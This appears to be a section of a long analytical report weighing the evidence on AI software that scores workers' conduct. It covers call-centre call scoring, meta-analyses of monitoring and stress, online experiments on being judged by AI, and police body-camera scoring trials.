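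However, a difference in scores between groups does not prove that the software is less accurate for one of them. The Stanford model rated officers' speech as less respectful to Black drivers than to white ones, and the researchers attributed the difference to the officers' behaviour. If agents with a particular accent score lower, the software may be misreading them, or callers may be ruder to them and make the calls go worse. An employer can distinguish between these explanations by asking people familiar with the accent to rate the same calls without seeing the scores.

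### The supervisor's own errors

Employers can reply that supervisors are unreliable too. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (2026) supports them. It found that the group a rater belonged to was the only background characteristic that significantly predicted their ratings of respect in traffic stops. The coefficient was 0.54 for respect shown by officers and 0.50 for respect shown by drivers, though the latter only just reached significance. The researchers attribute the difference between groups to raters' experience of the criminal justice system.

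In Dallas, the median ratings of community members, academics and police supervisors barely differed, so a rater's background doesn't always matter much. Ratings probably depend more on the rater when a manager appraises an employee than when someone rates a stranger's traffic stop, because managers bring friendships, grudges and memories of past arguments to an appraisal. Tiredness also matters. The students who rated footage during TrustStat's development found the work so taxing that the researchers limited how many videos they could rate in a day.

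Software can score far more calls than a supervisor who samples a few, which reduces random error but not consistent bias. If an agent's warmth score varies from call to call with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four calls will typically be off by about 10/√4 = 5 points, and the average of 400 calls by about 10/√400 = 0.5. But if the software scores every call 6 points too low because of the agent's accent, the average of 400 calls will still be about 6 points too low, and it will look more trustworthy because it hardly changes from month to month.

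A supervisor's prejudice doesn't fade with more calls either. It usually affects one team, though, and another supervisor may disagree, whereas the software's error affects the whole firm. On the other hand, an employer can measure and correct a constant error much more easily in software than in a person. The employers' reply therefore justifies comparing software with supervisors on the same calls, against an outcome that neither decides, such as whether the customer had to ring back, but it doesn't justify assuming that the software is more accurate.

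### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm, if what it looks for is rare. Suppose a firm handles 10,000 calls and agents are hostile in 1 per cent of them, or 100 calls. The detector catches 90 per cent of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- Hostile calls flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Other calls flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
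- Share of flags that are right: 90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4 per cent

About 85 per cent of the flags are false. The detector still classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 calls correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate, because only 100 of the calls should be flagged. The main reason so many flags are wrong is the 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If it fell to 0.5 per cent, there would be about 50 false flags, and 64.5 per cent of all flags would be correct.

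The detector could still be useful for deciding which calls a person should hear. At twelve minutes a call, listening to all 585 flagged calls would take 117 hours and find 90 hostile ones, compared with about six in 585 calls chosen at random. But if the flags went onto agents' records without anyone listening to the calls, 495 of them would be wrong.

If 50 agents share the calls equally, each takes 200. An agent who is never hostile can expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false flags. An agent who is hostile in 20 of the 200 calls can expect 18 correct flags and 9 false ones, 27 in total, so the number of flags separates the two. But if the software's false-alarm rate is three times as high for an agent with an unfamiliar accent, that agent can expect 30 flags without ever being hostile, and will look worse than the agent who is hostile in one call out of ten.

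An employer rarely knows either error rate in advance. To measure them, someone has to listen to calls the software did not flag as well as those it did, and decide what counts as hostile. A random sample of 500 calls would contain only about five hostile ones, too few to tell a detector that catches 90 per cent of them from one that catches 60 per cent.

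## Pooled studies of electronic monitoring

Both false and correct flags can put workers under stress, because either way the workers know they are being monitored. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1980s, mostly with older kinds of electronic monitoring such as keystroke counts and recorded calls. Several teams have since combined the results in meta-analyses, which convert the findings of separate studies to a common scale and average them, usually giving more weight to larger or more precise studies.

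Suppose three studies measure the correlation between monitoring and stress. The first has 50 workers and finds 0.30, the second has 150 and finds 0.10, and the third has 300 and finds 0.05. The plain average is 0.15, but weighting each result by the number of workers gives 45/500 = 0.09. Weighting keeps one small study, whose result may be due to chance, from dominating the average, but it doesn't correct a flaw that all three studies share. Researchers also adjust the results for problems such as unreliable questionnaires, often without enough evidence that the data fit the assumptions behind the adjustment, as Morris (2023) warns.

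A correlation of about 0.1 comes up repeatedly in this research. In a group of 100 monitored and 100 unmonitored workers, a correlation of that size between monitoring and stress would mean that about 54 of the monitored workers and 46 of the unmonitored ones were above the group's median stress level. That difference is too small to predict whether a particular worker will feel stressed. But if monitoring causes the difference, an employer that starts monitoring 5,000 people would push about 400 of them above that level.

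### The average effects

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 233 results from 70 samples of workers and students. Some samples were measured on more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Samples | People | Average correlation with monitoring | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
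| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Counterproductive behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that monitoring would be associated with better performance, as agency theory implies. The average association across the studies was almost exactly zero, and even the upper end of the confidence interval was only a very small gain.

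Counterproductive behaviour includes working less than agreed, browsing the web on company time and mistreating colleagues. It was slightly more common where there was more monitoring, although deterrence should reduce it. Siegel and his co-authors read this as support for Frey's argument that workers respond to distrust by behaving worse. That is possible, but all but one of the samples came from workplaces, and the behaviour was always reported by workers or their colleagues. Firms that already have trouble with shirking have more reason to install monitoring, which would produce the same correlation.

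Another team reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people. An enlarged version, published in *Personnel Psychology* in 2022, covers 94 samples and 23,461 people. It reports no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and more stress among monitored workers however the monitoring is designed. The 2020 version had found a small gain on the main tasks of the job, with a correlation of 0.11, so the performance result depends somewhat on which studies are included. The 2020 correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.23. The two teams searched the same literature and probably included many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent experiments would give.

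Siegel and his co-authors argue that small effects matter because many people work under monitoring for hours a day over many years. The effects may well build up, but workers may also get used to being monitored. Ravid's team lists that as an open question, and answering it requires measuring stress more than once.

### Laboratory and workplace

In the studies pooled by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring was linked to stress only in workplaces. The average correlation was 0.00 across 13 laboratory samples and 0.16 across 21 field samples. The laboratory and field averages were closer for job satisfaction (−0.10 and −0.13) and for performance (−0.03 and 0.04).

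The researchers conclude that laboratory experiments probably understate the effects. This is plausible, because participants' pay and jobs did not depend on the results. One experiment had undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, and another had them fold paper aeroplanes.

But the field studies may overstate the effects. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, in which the researchers decided who would be monitored, but only three of the field studies were. The others compared groups or asked workers about both their monitoring and their stress. Suppose a firm monitors the agents on its complaints line but not its back-office staff. The agents may report more stress because they talk to angry customers all day, and researchers relying on a survey could easily attribute that stress to the monitoring. Both explanations are probably partly right, which would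 put the true correlation with stress somewhere between 0 and 0.16.

A much larger and more recent survey has the same weakness. Müller, Danailova and colleagues (2026), in *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems*, analysed telephone interviews from 2022 with 27,242 workers in 29 European countries. The interviewers asked whether the employer used digital devices to monitor workers, to allocate their tasks or shifts, and to have third parties rate their performance. Only monitoring was linked to all five health problems in the survey: stress, fatigue, headaches, muscle or joint pain, and accidents.

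Monitored workers had 11 per cent higher odds of reporting stress, depression or anxiety, which would mean about 30 per cent reporting them in a group where 28 per cent otherwise would. By comparison, each ordinary stressor a worker reported, such as time pressure or bullying, raised the odds by 85 per cent. The researchers adjusted the 11 per cent figure for those stressors, which may remove too much. If monitoring harms people partly by making them hurry, adjusting for time pressure hides some of the harm.

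### Targets and feedback

Live cues and call scores give workers feedback, and the pooled results seem unfavourable to monitoring that does this. Siegel and colleagues found that monitoring correlated at 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction when the system gave feedback, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 when it did not. Performance did not clearly improve with feedback.

However, all the samples without feedback that measured stress or job satisfaction came from laboratories, as did 20 of the 21 that measured performance. With feedback, three of the four samples that measured stress and both that measured job satisfaction came from workplaces. The comparison between feedback and no feedback is therefore largely a comparison between workplaces and laboratories, and it is unclear from these numbers how much of the difference the feedback caused. The researchers also suggest that much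 of the feedback was unhelpful, such as a running total of work completed. A cue telling an agent to slow down differs from a running total because it contains advice.

Monitoring had a correlation of −0.25 with job satisfaction when workers had performance targets and −0.08 when they did not, but the first figure comes from two samples with 120 people in total. Targets made no clear difference to stress. The stronger negative correlation with job satisfaction is what one would expect if a target turns a record of someone's work into a standard they can fail, though Siegel and his co-authors rightly call all these comparisons tentative.

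### Openness and control

How an employer monitors seems to matter for workers' attitudes. In a separate analysis, Ravid and colleagues compared people under different forms of monitoring, rather than monitored people with unmonitored ones. Where employers were more open about the monitoring, workers had better attitudes overall (a correlation of 0.24) and thought their treatment fairer (0.22). Workers with more control over how or when they were monitored also had better attitudes (0.24). Attitudes were worse under more invasive monitoring (−0.17), which covers more of what a worker does, singles out individuals or leaves them less control. The 2022 article reached the same conclusion about openness and invasiveness.

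These correlations are larger than the ones for monitoring itself, and they point to changes an employer could make. They don't show that openness reduces stress, because the team had only two samples on that question, too few to pool. An agent who knows which phrases the software counts might trust the employer more and still dread the monthly score. *The power of precision*, published online in late 2024, however, reports that algorithmic monitoring was associated with better employee well-being, and more so when the employer was open about how the algorithms worked.

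### Whether a developmental purpose removes the harm

The pooled studies have barely tested the common claim that monitoring does no harm if its purpose is to help workers develop. Siegel, König and Lazar found too few studies of developmental monitoring to draw any conclusions about job satisfaction or stress. On performance they had two laboratory samples, with an average correlation of 0.00 and an interval from −0.17 to 0.17. In the 2020 analysis by Ravid's team, no study of developmental monitoring had measured stress. Three had measured attitudes, and although the average was favourable (0.20), the interval ran from −0.26 to 0.61. So, at least in 2020, the finding that monitoring raises stress whatever its design did not cover developmental monitoring, which is what vendors say they offer.

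Siegel, König and Jörg (2025), in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*, collected 391 questionnaires from workers at 29 industrial firms in south-west Germany. Workers marked which of 15 monitoring techniques their firm used, and rated how much the data collection helped their development and how much it pressured them. Stress was higher in firms where workers reported more techniques, by about 0.10 on a five-point scale for each extra technique. Job satisfaction and engagement (enthusiasm for the work) showed no such link.

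The researchers expected a developmental purpose to weaken the harm, but it did not do so consistently. Between firms, monitoring had a worse relationship with satisfaction and engagement where workers saw its purpose as more developmental. Between individuals within a firm, the relationship was very slightly better for engagement and no different for satisfaction. Neither consultation by supervisors nor the influence of the works council, an elected body that represents employees within a firm, made a clear difference. Firms with a works council used about as many monitoring techniques as those without one, 5.8 against 5.6 on average.

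These null results are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. Within firms, each extra monitoring technique was associated with about 0.05 more stress. For each point higher that a worker rates the purpose as developmental, the estimated change in that figure ranges from −0.05 to 0.04. The data are therefore consistent with a one-point increase either cancelling the extra stress or nearly doubling it. Everyone in the survey also worked under German law, which already restricts monitoring, and the researchers think purpose might matter more in countries with weaker protection.

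Perhaps the most useful result is that workers who thought the monitoring helped their development were somewhat more likely to think it also controlled them, with a correlation of 0.19 within firms and 0.51 between firms. Workers evidently did not see coaching and control as alternatives. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance*, found something comparable among 223 employees in China, where developmental and preventive monitoring were both associated with better performance. What managers can do with the data may matter more than the purpose they announce. In a scenario study summarised by the German university FAU in *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), people reacted worse when managers had access to the data.

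Few studies have tested whether coaching scores cause stress, and the only direct test so far gives little support to an employer's claim that they cause none.

### Opposite effects in one average

The average correlation between monitoring and performance is close to zero, but the spread of results suggests that monitoring helps in some places and harms in others. Siegel, König and Lazar estimated that the true correlation varied between studies with a standard deviation of 0.10 around an average of −0.01. If the variation follows a bell curve, monitoring goes with better performance in about 46 per cent of settings and with worse performance in the rest. For stress, where the average was 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.18, the same assumption implies that monitored people are less stressed in roughly a quarter of settings.

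Monitoring may help performance in call centres. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) reports that agents whose employer assessed them more often scored better on call quality. The higher scores may not mean that the calls were better, though, because agents may have learned what the assessors were looking for.

The same system can also affect different workers in opposite ways. *The double-edged sword effect of algorithmic management on work engagement* found that delivery workers who saw algorithmic management as a threat were less engaged, while those who saw it as a challenge were more engaged. Workers with more emotional stability, or more support from the company, were more likely to see it as a challenge.

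König's (2024) review of several strands of this research, *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, also suggests that the averages are small because opposite effects, such as discipline and resentment, offset each other. König expects the balance to depend on the person, the job and national law, and asks for studies that follow workers over time. König co-wrote both Siegel papers, so the review is not an independent check on them.

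### Older monitoring and AI judgments

Half the studies pooled by Siegel, König and Lazar date from 2009 or earlier. Most took place in call centres or laboratories, and 40 of the 63 were American. Ravid's team found few studies of monitoring aimed at thoughts, feelings or physiology. The monitoring studied mostly recorded what workers had done, such as how many entries they had typed, and workers could rarely dispute the record's accuracy. An agent has reason to dispute the assessment when software marks a polite call as cold, but the pooled correlations don't show how often that happens or how much it adds to the stress of being monitored.

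*A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest pooled evidence on algorithmic judgment. Across 73 samples with 24,578 people, algorithmic personnel decisions were associated with lower perceived fairness and less trust, and made the organisation less attractive. The size of the effect depended on how much of the decision the algorithm made and on the type of interaction. The analysis covers people's views of personnel decisions in general, including the views of job applicants, so it provides little evidence about how agents behave while software is scoring their calls.

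## Online experiments on being judged by AI

When a call centre switches from a supervisor who checks a sample of calls to software that scores every call, it changes both who judges workers and how often they are judged. Online experiments can change only the judge. Researchers give people the same task, tell some that AI will assess it and others that a person will, and compare what they do. Random assignment lets most of these comparisons avoid the main weakness of the workplace surveys, in which monitored workers may have had more stressful jobs to begin with.

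### Guessing at the criteria

People who don't know an assessor's criteria tend to guess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people guess differently when the assessor is AI. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task, but they weren't told what the task was. On seven-point scales, those facing AI described their approach as more analytical than those facing a human did (an average of 6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences are a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person facing AI described their approach as more analytical than about two-thirds of the people facing a human did.

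The participants also rated how strongly they thought the assessor favoured analytical traits over intuitive ones, giving the AI 5.79 and the person 4.19. Goergen and colleagues argue that this belief causes the change in self-presentation. To test this, they tried to weaken the belief and see whether the behaviour changed.

In one task, participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well the traits described them. The ranking helped decide who entered a pool of research participants. The ranks of the four analytical traits add up to 10 if all four come first, 26 if all four come last and 18 for an even mix. In the first experiment with this task, 1,789 people had a median total of 16 when an algorithm assessed them and 18 when a person did. This difference is small, equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places.

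In the next experiment, with 2,321 people, the median score was 18 for people facing an algorithm and 20 for people facing a human assessor, with lower scores meaning that people presented themselves as more analytical. Another group facing the algorithm first wrote down why their expectations of it might be wrong, and their median was also 20. In a stronger version with a further 2,370 people, one group wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. They presented themselves as less analytical (21) than people facing a human assessor (20). This is good evidence that people's beliefs about the algorithm affect how they present themselves, although the writing task led many people to drop out. In the first of these two experiments, 196 people dropped out of the writing group, against 27 and 28 in the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually willing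 to reconsider their expectations.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to correct the belief. In a sample of 1,166 people chosen to match the American population, the effect was 0.30 of a standard deviation and did not depend on how much participants knew about AI or how often they used it. It was weaker among older participants and not detectable above about age 62.

The evidence from real applicants is weaker. Goergen and colleagues advertised two event-planning jobs on Upwork that differed only in whether AI or a person would assess the applications. Among the 278 applicants, those who expected AI assessment described themselves as slightly more analytical (4.41 against 4.02), but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment, and freelancers who disliked AI assessment could ignore the invitation. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment firm's game-based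 tests. Those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were a little more likely to report adjusting their behaviour, with a correlation of 0.12. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), the firm's software does not use AI, so any adjustment was based on a mistaken belief.

Another experiment, with 1,138 people, included a group that described themselves without being assessed. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people assessed by a human and 5.85 for those assessed by AI. People presented themselves as more analytical to either assessor, but the shift was more than twice as large for AI. Participants answered again at least four days later, some under a different assessor.

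The researchers then calculated that if an employer accepted only candidates scoring above 6, 27 per cent of participants would be selected only if AI assessed them. This selection was hypothetical, and the researchers chose the threshold of 6 as an example, though they report similar patterns with others. Some of the 27 per cent probably reflects ordinary inconsistency, since a person who scores 5.8 one week may score 6.2 the next. The main article gives no figure for the people who would pass only under a human assessor, which is needed for comparison. That group is presumably smaller, because the average score rose under AI, but the net effect on who gets the job must still be less than 27 per cent.

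These results suggest that agents who know only that AI scores their calls might hold back the warmth and intuition that the employer wants to encourage. In the experiment with the unassessed group, people facing AI assessment also rated themselves lower on creativity and on ethical and social considerations. However, agents who can see which phrases earn points do not need to guess, and will more likely recite those phrases, as the multitask argument implies. Guessing therefore probably has the most effect in the first weeks of a new system, or where the employer keeps the criteria secret. Klesse advises employers to disclose both the use of AI and the criteria.

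Many employers assure people that a human makes the final decision. In an experiment with 2,330 people, this assurance roughly halved the effect. The median total was 18 when an algorithm alone assessed them, 19 when AI did the early stages and a person decided, and 20 when only people assessed them. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) quotes de Bellis as saying that, as people adapt to AI, "our humanity is lost", but a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale is weak evidence for that claim.

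### More words, but not better ones

Goergen's participants mostly described themselves, whereas Almog and colleagues looked at what people produce when AI judges paid work. They recruited 208 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs. About half learned that ChatGPT would grade the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. The criteria for both groups were that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption that ranked in the top 30 per cent for its photograph earned a $1 bonus.

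People writing for ChatGPT produced longer captions than people writing for a human (251 characters on average, against 229) and took less time (85 seconds against 94). They also pasted text into more of their captions (20.1 per cent against 10.4 per cent).

Whether people who wrote for ChatGPT produced worse captions depends on who graded them. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption out of 9, whichever judge the writer expected. ChatGPT gave lower grades to people who had written for ChatGPT than to the others (6.05 against 6.32), while the students gave them slightly higher grades (5.07 against 4.97).

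Length explains much of this disagreement. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer. The students gave about one extra point for every 100 additional characters, which predicts a gain of about 0.22 points, but they graded these captions only 0.10 higher. ChatGPT gave only about half a point per 100 characters, which predicts a gain of 0.11, but it graded them 0.27 lower. At equal length, people who expected ChatGPT to judge them therefore received lower grades from both, by 0.12 points from the students and 0.38 from ChatGPT. Across several ways of grading, the gap was between 12 and 21 per cent of a standard deviation.

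Comparing captions of equal length is not entirely fair, though, because the judge affected the length. Suppose a woman would write 230 characters for a human grader but adds a padded clause for ChatGPT and reaches 250. The analysis compares her caption with one by somebody who wrote 250 characters for a human without padding. Hers looks worse even if her first 230 characters are as good as what she would have written for a human. The result is therefore better evidence that the extra length was partly padding than that people wrote badly. In a call centre, the equivalent padding would be longer apologies.

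The experiment's design rules out the explanation that people slack off because they expect AI to grade leniently. Each bonus depended on ranking above others graded by the same judge, so a lenient judge would have helped everyone's rivals too. Pasting does not explain the lower quality either. The students gave pasted captions higher grades than typed ones, and ChatGPT gave lower grades to people who had written for ChatGPT, whether or not they had pasted. Pasting does explain the difference in speed, since typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones.

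Not all pasting involves AI, but people seem reluctant to admit using it. Only 13 of the 208 participants acknowledged using a tool such as ChatGPT. The researchers then offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would attribute any of their captions to AI, and 29 predicted it would. Half of the 26 people who had pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions predicted it would not.

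Almog and colleagues suggest that people may work more carefully for a human because a human's approval is more satisfying. Participants rated how happy a high score made them, leaving money aside, and averaged 4.41 out of 5 with a human judge and 4.09 with ChatGPT. The difference is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it. If the explanation is right, it is a problem for the simple deterrence argument, in which who the judge is should not matter as long as the odds and the rewards stay the same.

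### Autonomy and resistance

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied how people feel about being judged by an algorithm and how they perform under it. Their four experiments involved 1,195 people. They measured autonomy, the sense of choosing one's own actions, by asking, for example, whether the monitoring made people feel controlled.

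In two of the experiments, students joined a video call and thought up ideas for a theme park, first in a group and then alone. A research assistant monitored some of them. Others saw an "AI Technology Feed" in the call, which was really an ordinary Zoom account the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas.

In the first version, with 157 students, 30.9 per cent of those under the supposed AI later criticised the monitoring, against 6.6 per cent of those under the assistant. They also came up with fewer ideas when working alone, 6.1 on average against 8.4. But the assistant delivered the message aloud and then left, whereas the AI feed sent it in writing and stayed. A second version, with 117 students, removed these differences. Students under the AI still came up with fewer ideas, 6.2 on average against 7.7,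 a smaller gap of 0.43 of a standard deviation. Seven of the 60 students under the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with none of the 57 under the assistant. Students under the AI also reported less autonomy, at 3.91 against 4.61 on a seven-point scale.

Schlund and Zitek treat the lower output as resistance, but their analysis gives little support for this. Students who felt less autonomy were more likely to criticise the monitoring, but they did not produce fewer ideas. The researchers acknowledge that unease or distraction could equally explain the drop. The students earned nothing for extra ideas, whereas the caption writers could earn $1 for a good caption. This may be why output was lower under an AI judge in one experiment and higher in the other.

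In another experiment, 107 people recalled one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy under AI (2.81 against 3.32) and a stronger wish to resist, for example by avoiding or gaming the monitoring (3.54 against 2.93). The occasions may have differed in many other ways, which weakens the comparison.

The largest experiment most closely resembles call scoring. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Either an algorithm or a person did the analysis, and its purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them developmental feedback. People felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a person when the purpose was evaluation, but not when it was development.

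Changing the purpose also mattered more than changing the judge. Among people under the algorithm, switching from evaluation to development raised autonomy by 0.69 points and lowered intention to quit from 5.20 to 4.34. Replacing the algorithm with a person under evaluation raised autonomy by only 0.36 points. These results are the clearest experimental support so far for the vendors' claim that coaching is easier to accept than rating, though they depend on participants believing a description of the purpose. Schlund and Zitek warn of a severe backlash if an employer describes monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people.

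### Opposite results on tracking by algorithm

Some earlier experiments seem to show the reverse. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found in five experiments with 3,499 people that tracking is more acceptable when an algorithm does it alone. They let 117 students choose whether an algorithm or an analyst would run an app that tracked them during a test, and about 79 per cent chose the algorithm. They also showed 215 business students two job offers that differed only in who handled the data from a badge recording social interactions. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with a human analyst.

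Those students expected less negative judgment from the algorithm, and therefore more autonomy (2.71 against 2.29). This directly contradicts Schlund and Zitek, who adapted their autonomy scale from this earlier work and so measured much the same thing. The table compares the most similar experiments from each team. All figures are averages on seven-point scales, where higher is more favourable.

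| Experiment and stated purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, autonomy, evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Schlund and Zitek, autonomy, development | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance, personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Raveendhran and Fast, acceptance, feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |

Schlund and Zitek attribute the conflict to differences in purpose. In their view, the earlier experiments concerned more developmental settings, where people take an algorithm's feedback as information but a person's as judgement. This explanation fits their own results but not all of Raveendhran and Fast's. In the experiment in the bottom half of the table, 1,101 employed Americans imagined wearing a badge that tracked their conversations and tone of voice. Half learned that the company would use the data for business and personnel decisions. This group found the badge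 less acceptable but still preferred the algorithm, by a margin not significantly different from that in the feedback-only group.

A better explanation is who sees the data. Raveendhran and Fast told participants in the algorithm condition that "no humans view the data", whereas in the human condition someone from the company's personnel department observed and analysed it. Schlund and Zitek made no such promise about the sales calls, so participants could easily imagine an algorithm misjudging a call and a manager then reading the result, which would combine the drawbacks of both judges.

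The promise that no human would view the data also makes the personnel-decisions condition rather strange, because it is hard to see how a company could base promotions on such data. Participants may have paid more attention to the promise than to the threat. The studies also differed in how much the human observed. Raveendhran and Fast's analyst had access to everything the badge recorded, whereas Schlund and Zitek's human judge heard only a sample of calls, which is probably easier to tolerate.

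Wolff, Niessen and colleagues (2025), in *Who's watching you?*, described monitoring software to 886 people, telling some that only the employee could see the data and others that a manager could too. When managers had access, people felt a greater invasion of privacy, were more anxious about evaluation and accepted the software less. Those who strongly believed that companies should be open with data minded less. Neither a good relationship with the manager nor the support of a works council reduced the harm, although reading a sentence about either in a scenario is a poor substitute for having it. The study did not compare an algorithm with a human analyst, so it supports the explanation based on access but does not prove it. Settling the conflict would require varying the judge, the purpose and the access together, which none of the three teams did.

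On this reading, each set of results applies to a different product. A cue that appears on an agent's screen and then vanishes resembles the private algorithm that Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred, while a score stored on a supervisor's dashboard is closer to the evaluation that Schlund and Zitek's participants disliked. The preference for algorithms would therefore not support a vendor's case for a dashboard.

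People disliked monitoring less when only an algorithm did it, but they still preferred not to be monitored. In an experiment with 1,063 people, 82.4 per cent liked their imagined situation when the company did not monitor them, against 47.4 per cent when an algorithm did and about 41 per cent when a person did. In another, 1,003 people imagined working in an airline's call centre that offered them an optional smartwatch. For some of them, the watch tracked their work, including tone of voice, and sent the data only to a computer. They rated the feeling of being judged or evaluated at 5.62 out of 7, only slightly below the 5.98 reported when an analyst saw the data.

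In a scenario study, *Everything under Control?*, Wolff and Niessen (2023) found that people felt their privacy was invaded more when software took screenshots or read faces during social interactions than when it recorded only screen time.

### Little to lose

The caption writers earned $8 for taking part and an average of $14 with bonuses, for about 75 minutes. Schlund and Zitek paid 60 cents to each person who imagined the sales job. Nobody in these experiments could lose a salary or a career, which probably biases the results. Participants risk nothing by saying they would quit or by criticising the monitoring in a survey, so the experiments may exaggerate how often workers would do either. Participants also gain little by adapting to the score, so the experiments may underestimate how thoroughly an agent would adapt when a bonus or a job depends on it. Only workplace trials can show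 whether police officers or call-centre agents adapt in this way over months.

The experiments were also short. The longest brought people back after a few days, when the idea of an AI judge would still have been new. Opinions of AI are changing too. Schlund and Zitek collected their data before ChatGPT was available, when fewer people had seen software respond sensibly to what they wrote, and they recommend repeating the work as the technology develops.

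Participants also had no union and no history with a manager, and most of them worked or answered alone. Frey argues that monitoring does its damage within a relationship, which strangers on a website don't have. They also couldn't talk to one another and complain together, as dissatisfied workers often do.

Finally, participants had no way to get a judgment changed. In the theme-park experiments, every group received the message about producing too few ideas, however many it had produced. One student correctly complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", but could do so only in a comment at the end, when it made no difference. Dean's *Study* (2024), a Cornell University news release about the research, reports Zitek's advice that employers should either make monitoring more developmental or let people add context to the data. The second suggestion seems sensible, but the experiments did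 not test it.

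## Workplace trials with police, call-centre agents and teachers

The careers of police officers and call-centre agents may depend on their scores, unlike those of volunteers in online experiments. Some American police forces have bought software that scores how officers talk to the public, and two research teams have compared officers randomly assigned to work with and without it. A team of economists has also studied a European call centre that began using AI analysis of calls to train its staff. All three teams followed people for months, long enough for the workers to learn what the software rewards.

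### How Truleo scores an officer

Truleo, a Chicago company, sells software that transcribes the audio from police body cameras and searches the transcripts for particular kinds of language from the officer and the civilian. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who led a trial of the software, describes its dashboard in Asher's podcast interview *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. He says it grades an officer's previous day, with high grades for plenty of explanation and low grades for threats, insults or profanity. According to an account in Police Magazine, the company also counts empathy, gratitude, questions and formal address such as "sir" and "ma'am" as professional.

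One rule, simple enough for officers to learn, gives them points for professionalism when they use more than 25 words to explain something, according to Adams in NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024). Suppose an officer tells a driver, "I stopped you because you were doing 48 in a 30 zone," which is 12 words. Adding "and there's a school around the corner where children cross at this time of the afternoon" brings the explanation to 28 words and earns the points, although the driver already knew the reason. As with Burger King's count of polite phrases, the software detects specific acts but presents the result as a measure of manner. A transcript also leaves out tone, so a sarcastic explanation can score as well as a kind one.

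Both officers and supervisors can receive the results. The software automatically emails officers to praise them for a highly professional encounter or for staying calm with someone who is angry, according to the researcher Michael White in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* Supervisors can choose which behaviours the software flags, such as interrupting civilians, swearing, using force or muting the camera, according to ProPublica. In Vallejo, California, the company was to report regularly on the interactions with high and low scores, according to Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure, Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023).

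Scoring every encounter can get officers credit for good conduct as well as reveal misconduct. Nishant Joshi, the police chief in Alameda, California, told NPR that he especially values the software's ability to find officers who stay professional while someone swears at them. A supervisor who samples a few recordings would probably miss most of those encounters.

### Different improvements in two departments

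*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two trials of Truleo, one in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, and the other in the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina. The researchers preregistered both trials, recording their plans before analysing the results, which makes it harder to pick out flattering findings afterwards. They randomly assigned officers to work as usual, to receive Truleo's results directly, or to receive them through a supervisor.

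Aurora's officers had significantly fewer interactions with substandard professionalism, while Richland's deputies had more highly professional ones. The researchers call the findings "mixed but positive" and suggest that the effects depend on an agency's circumstances. Aurora was under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform its policing, while Richland had no such outside oversight.

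The figures in the press are larger and less certain. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports a 57 per cent fall in profanity, insults, threats and inappropriate language among 220 Aurora officers between July and December 2023. NHPR reports that highly professional behaviour "nearly doubled" among the monitored Richland deputies. Both figures come from an executive summary that the researchers wrote before the paper appeared. Adams later recalled the Richland gain as up to about 80 per cent. Such percentages also give little indication of how often the behaviour occurs. If officers used such language in 2 of every 100 interactions, a 57 per cent fall would remove just over one incident per 100.

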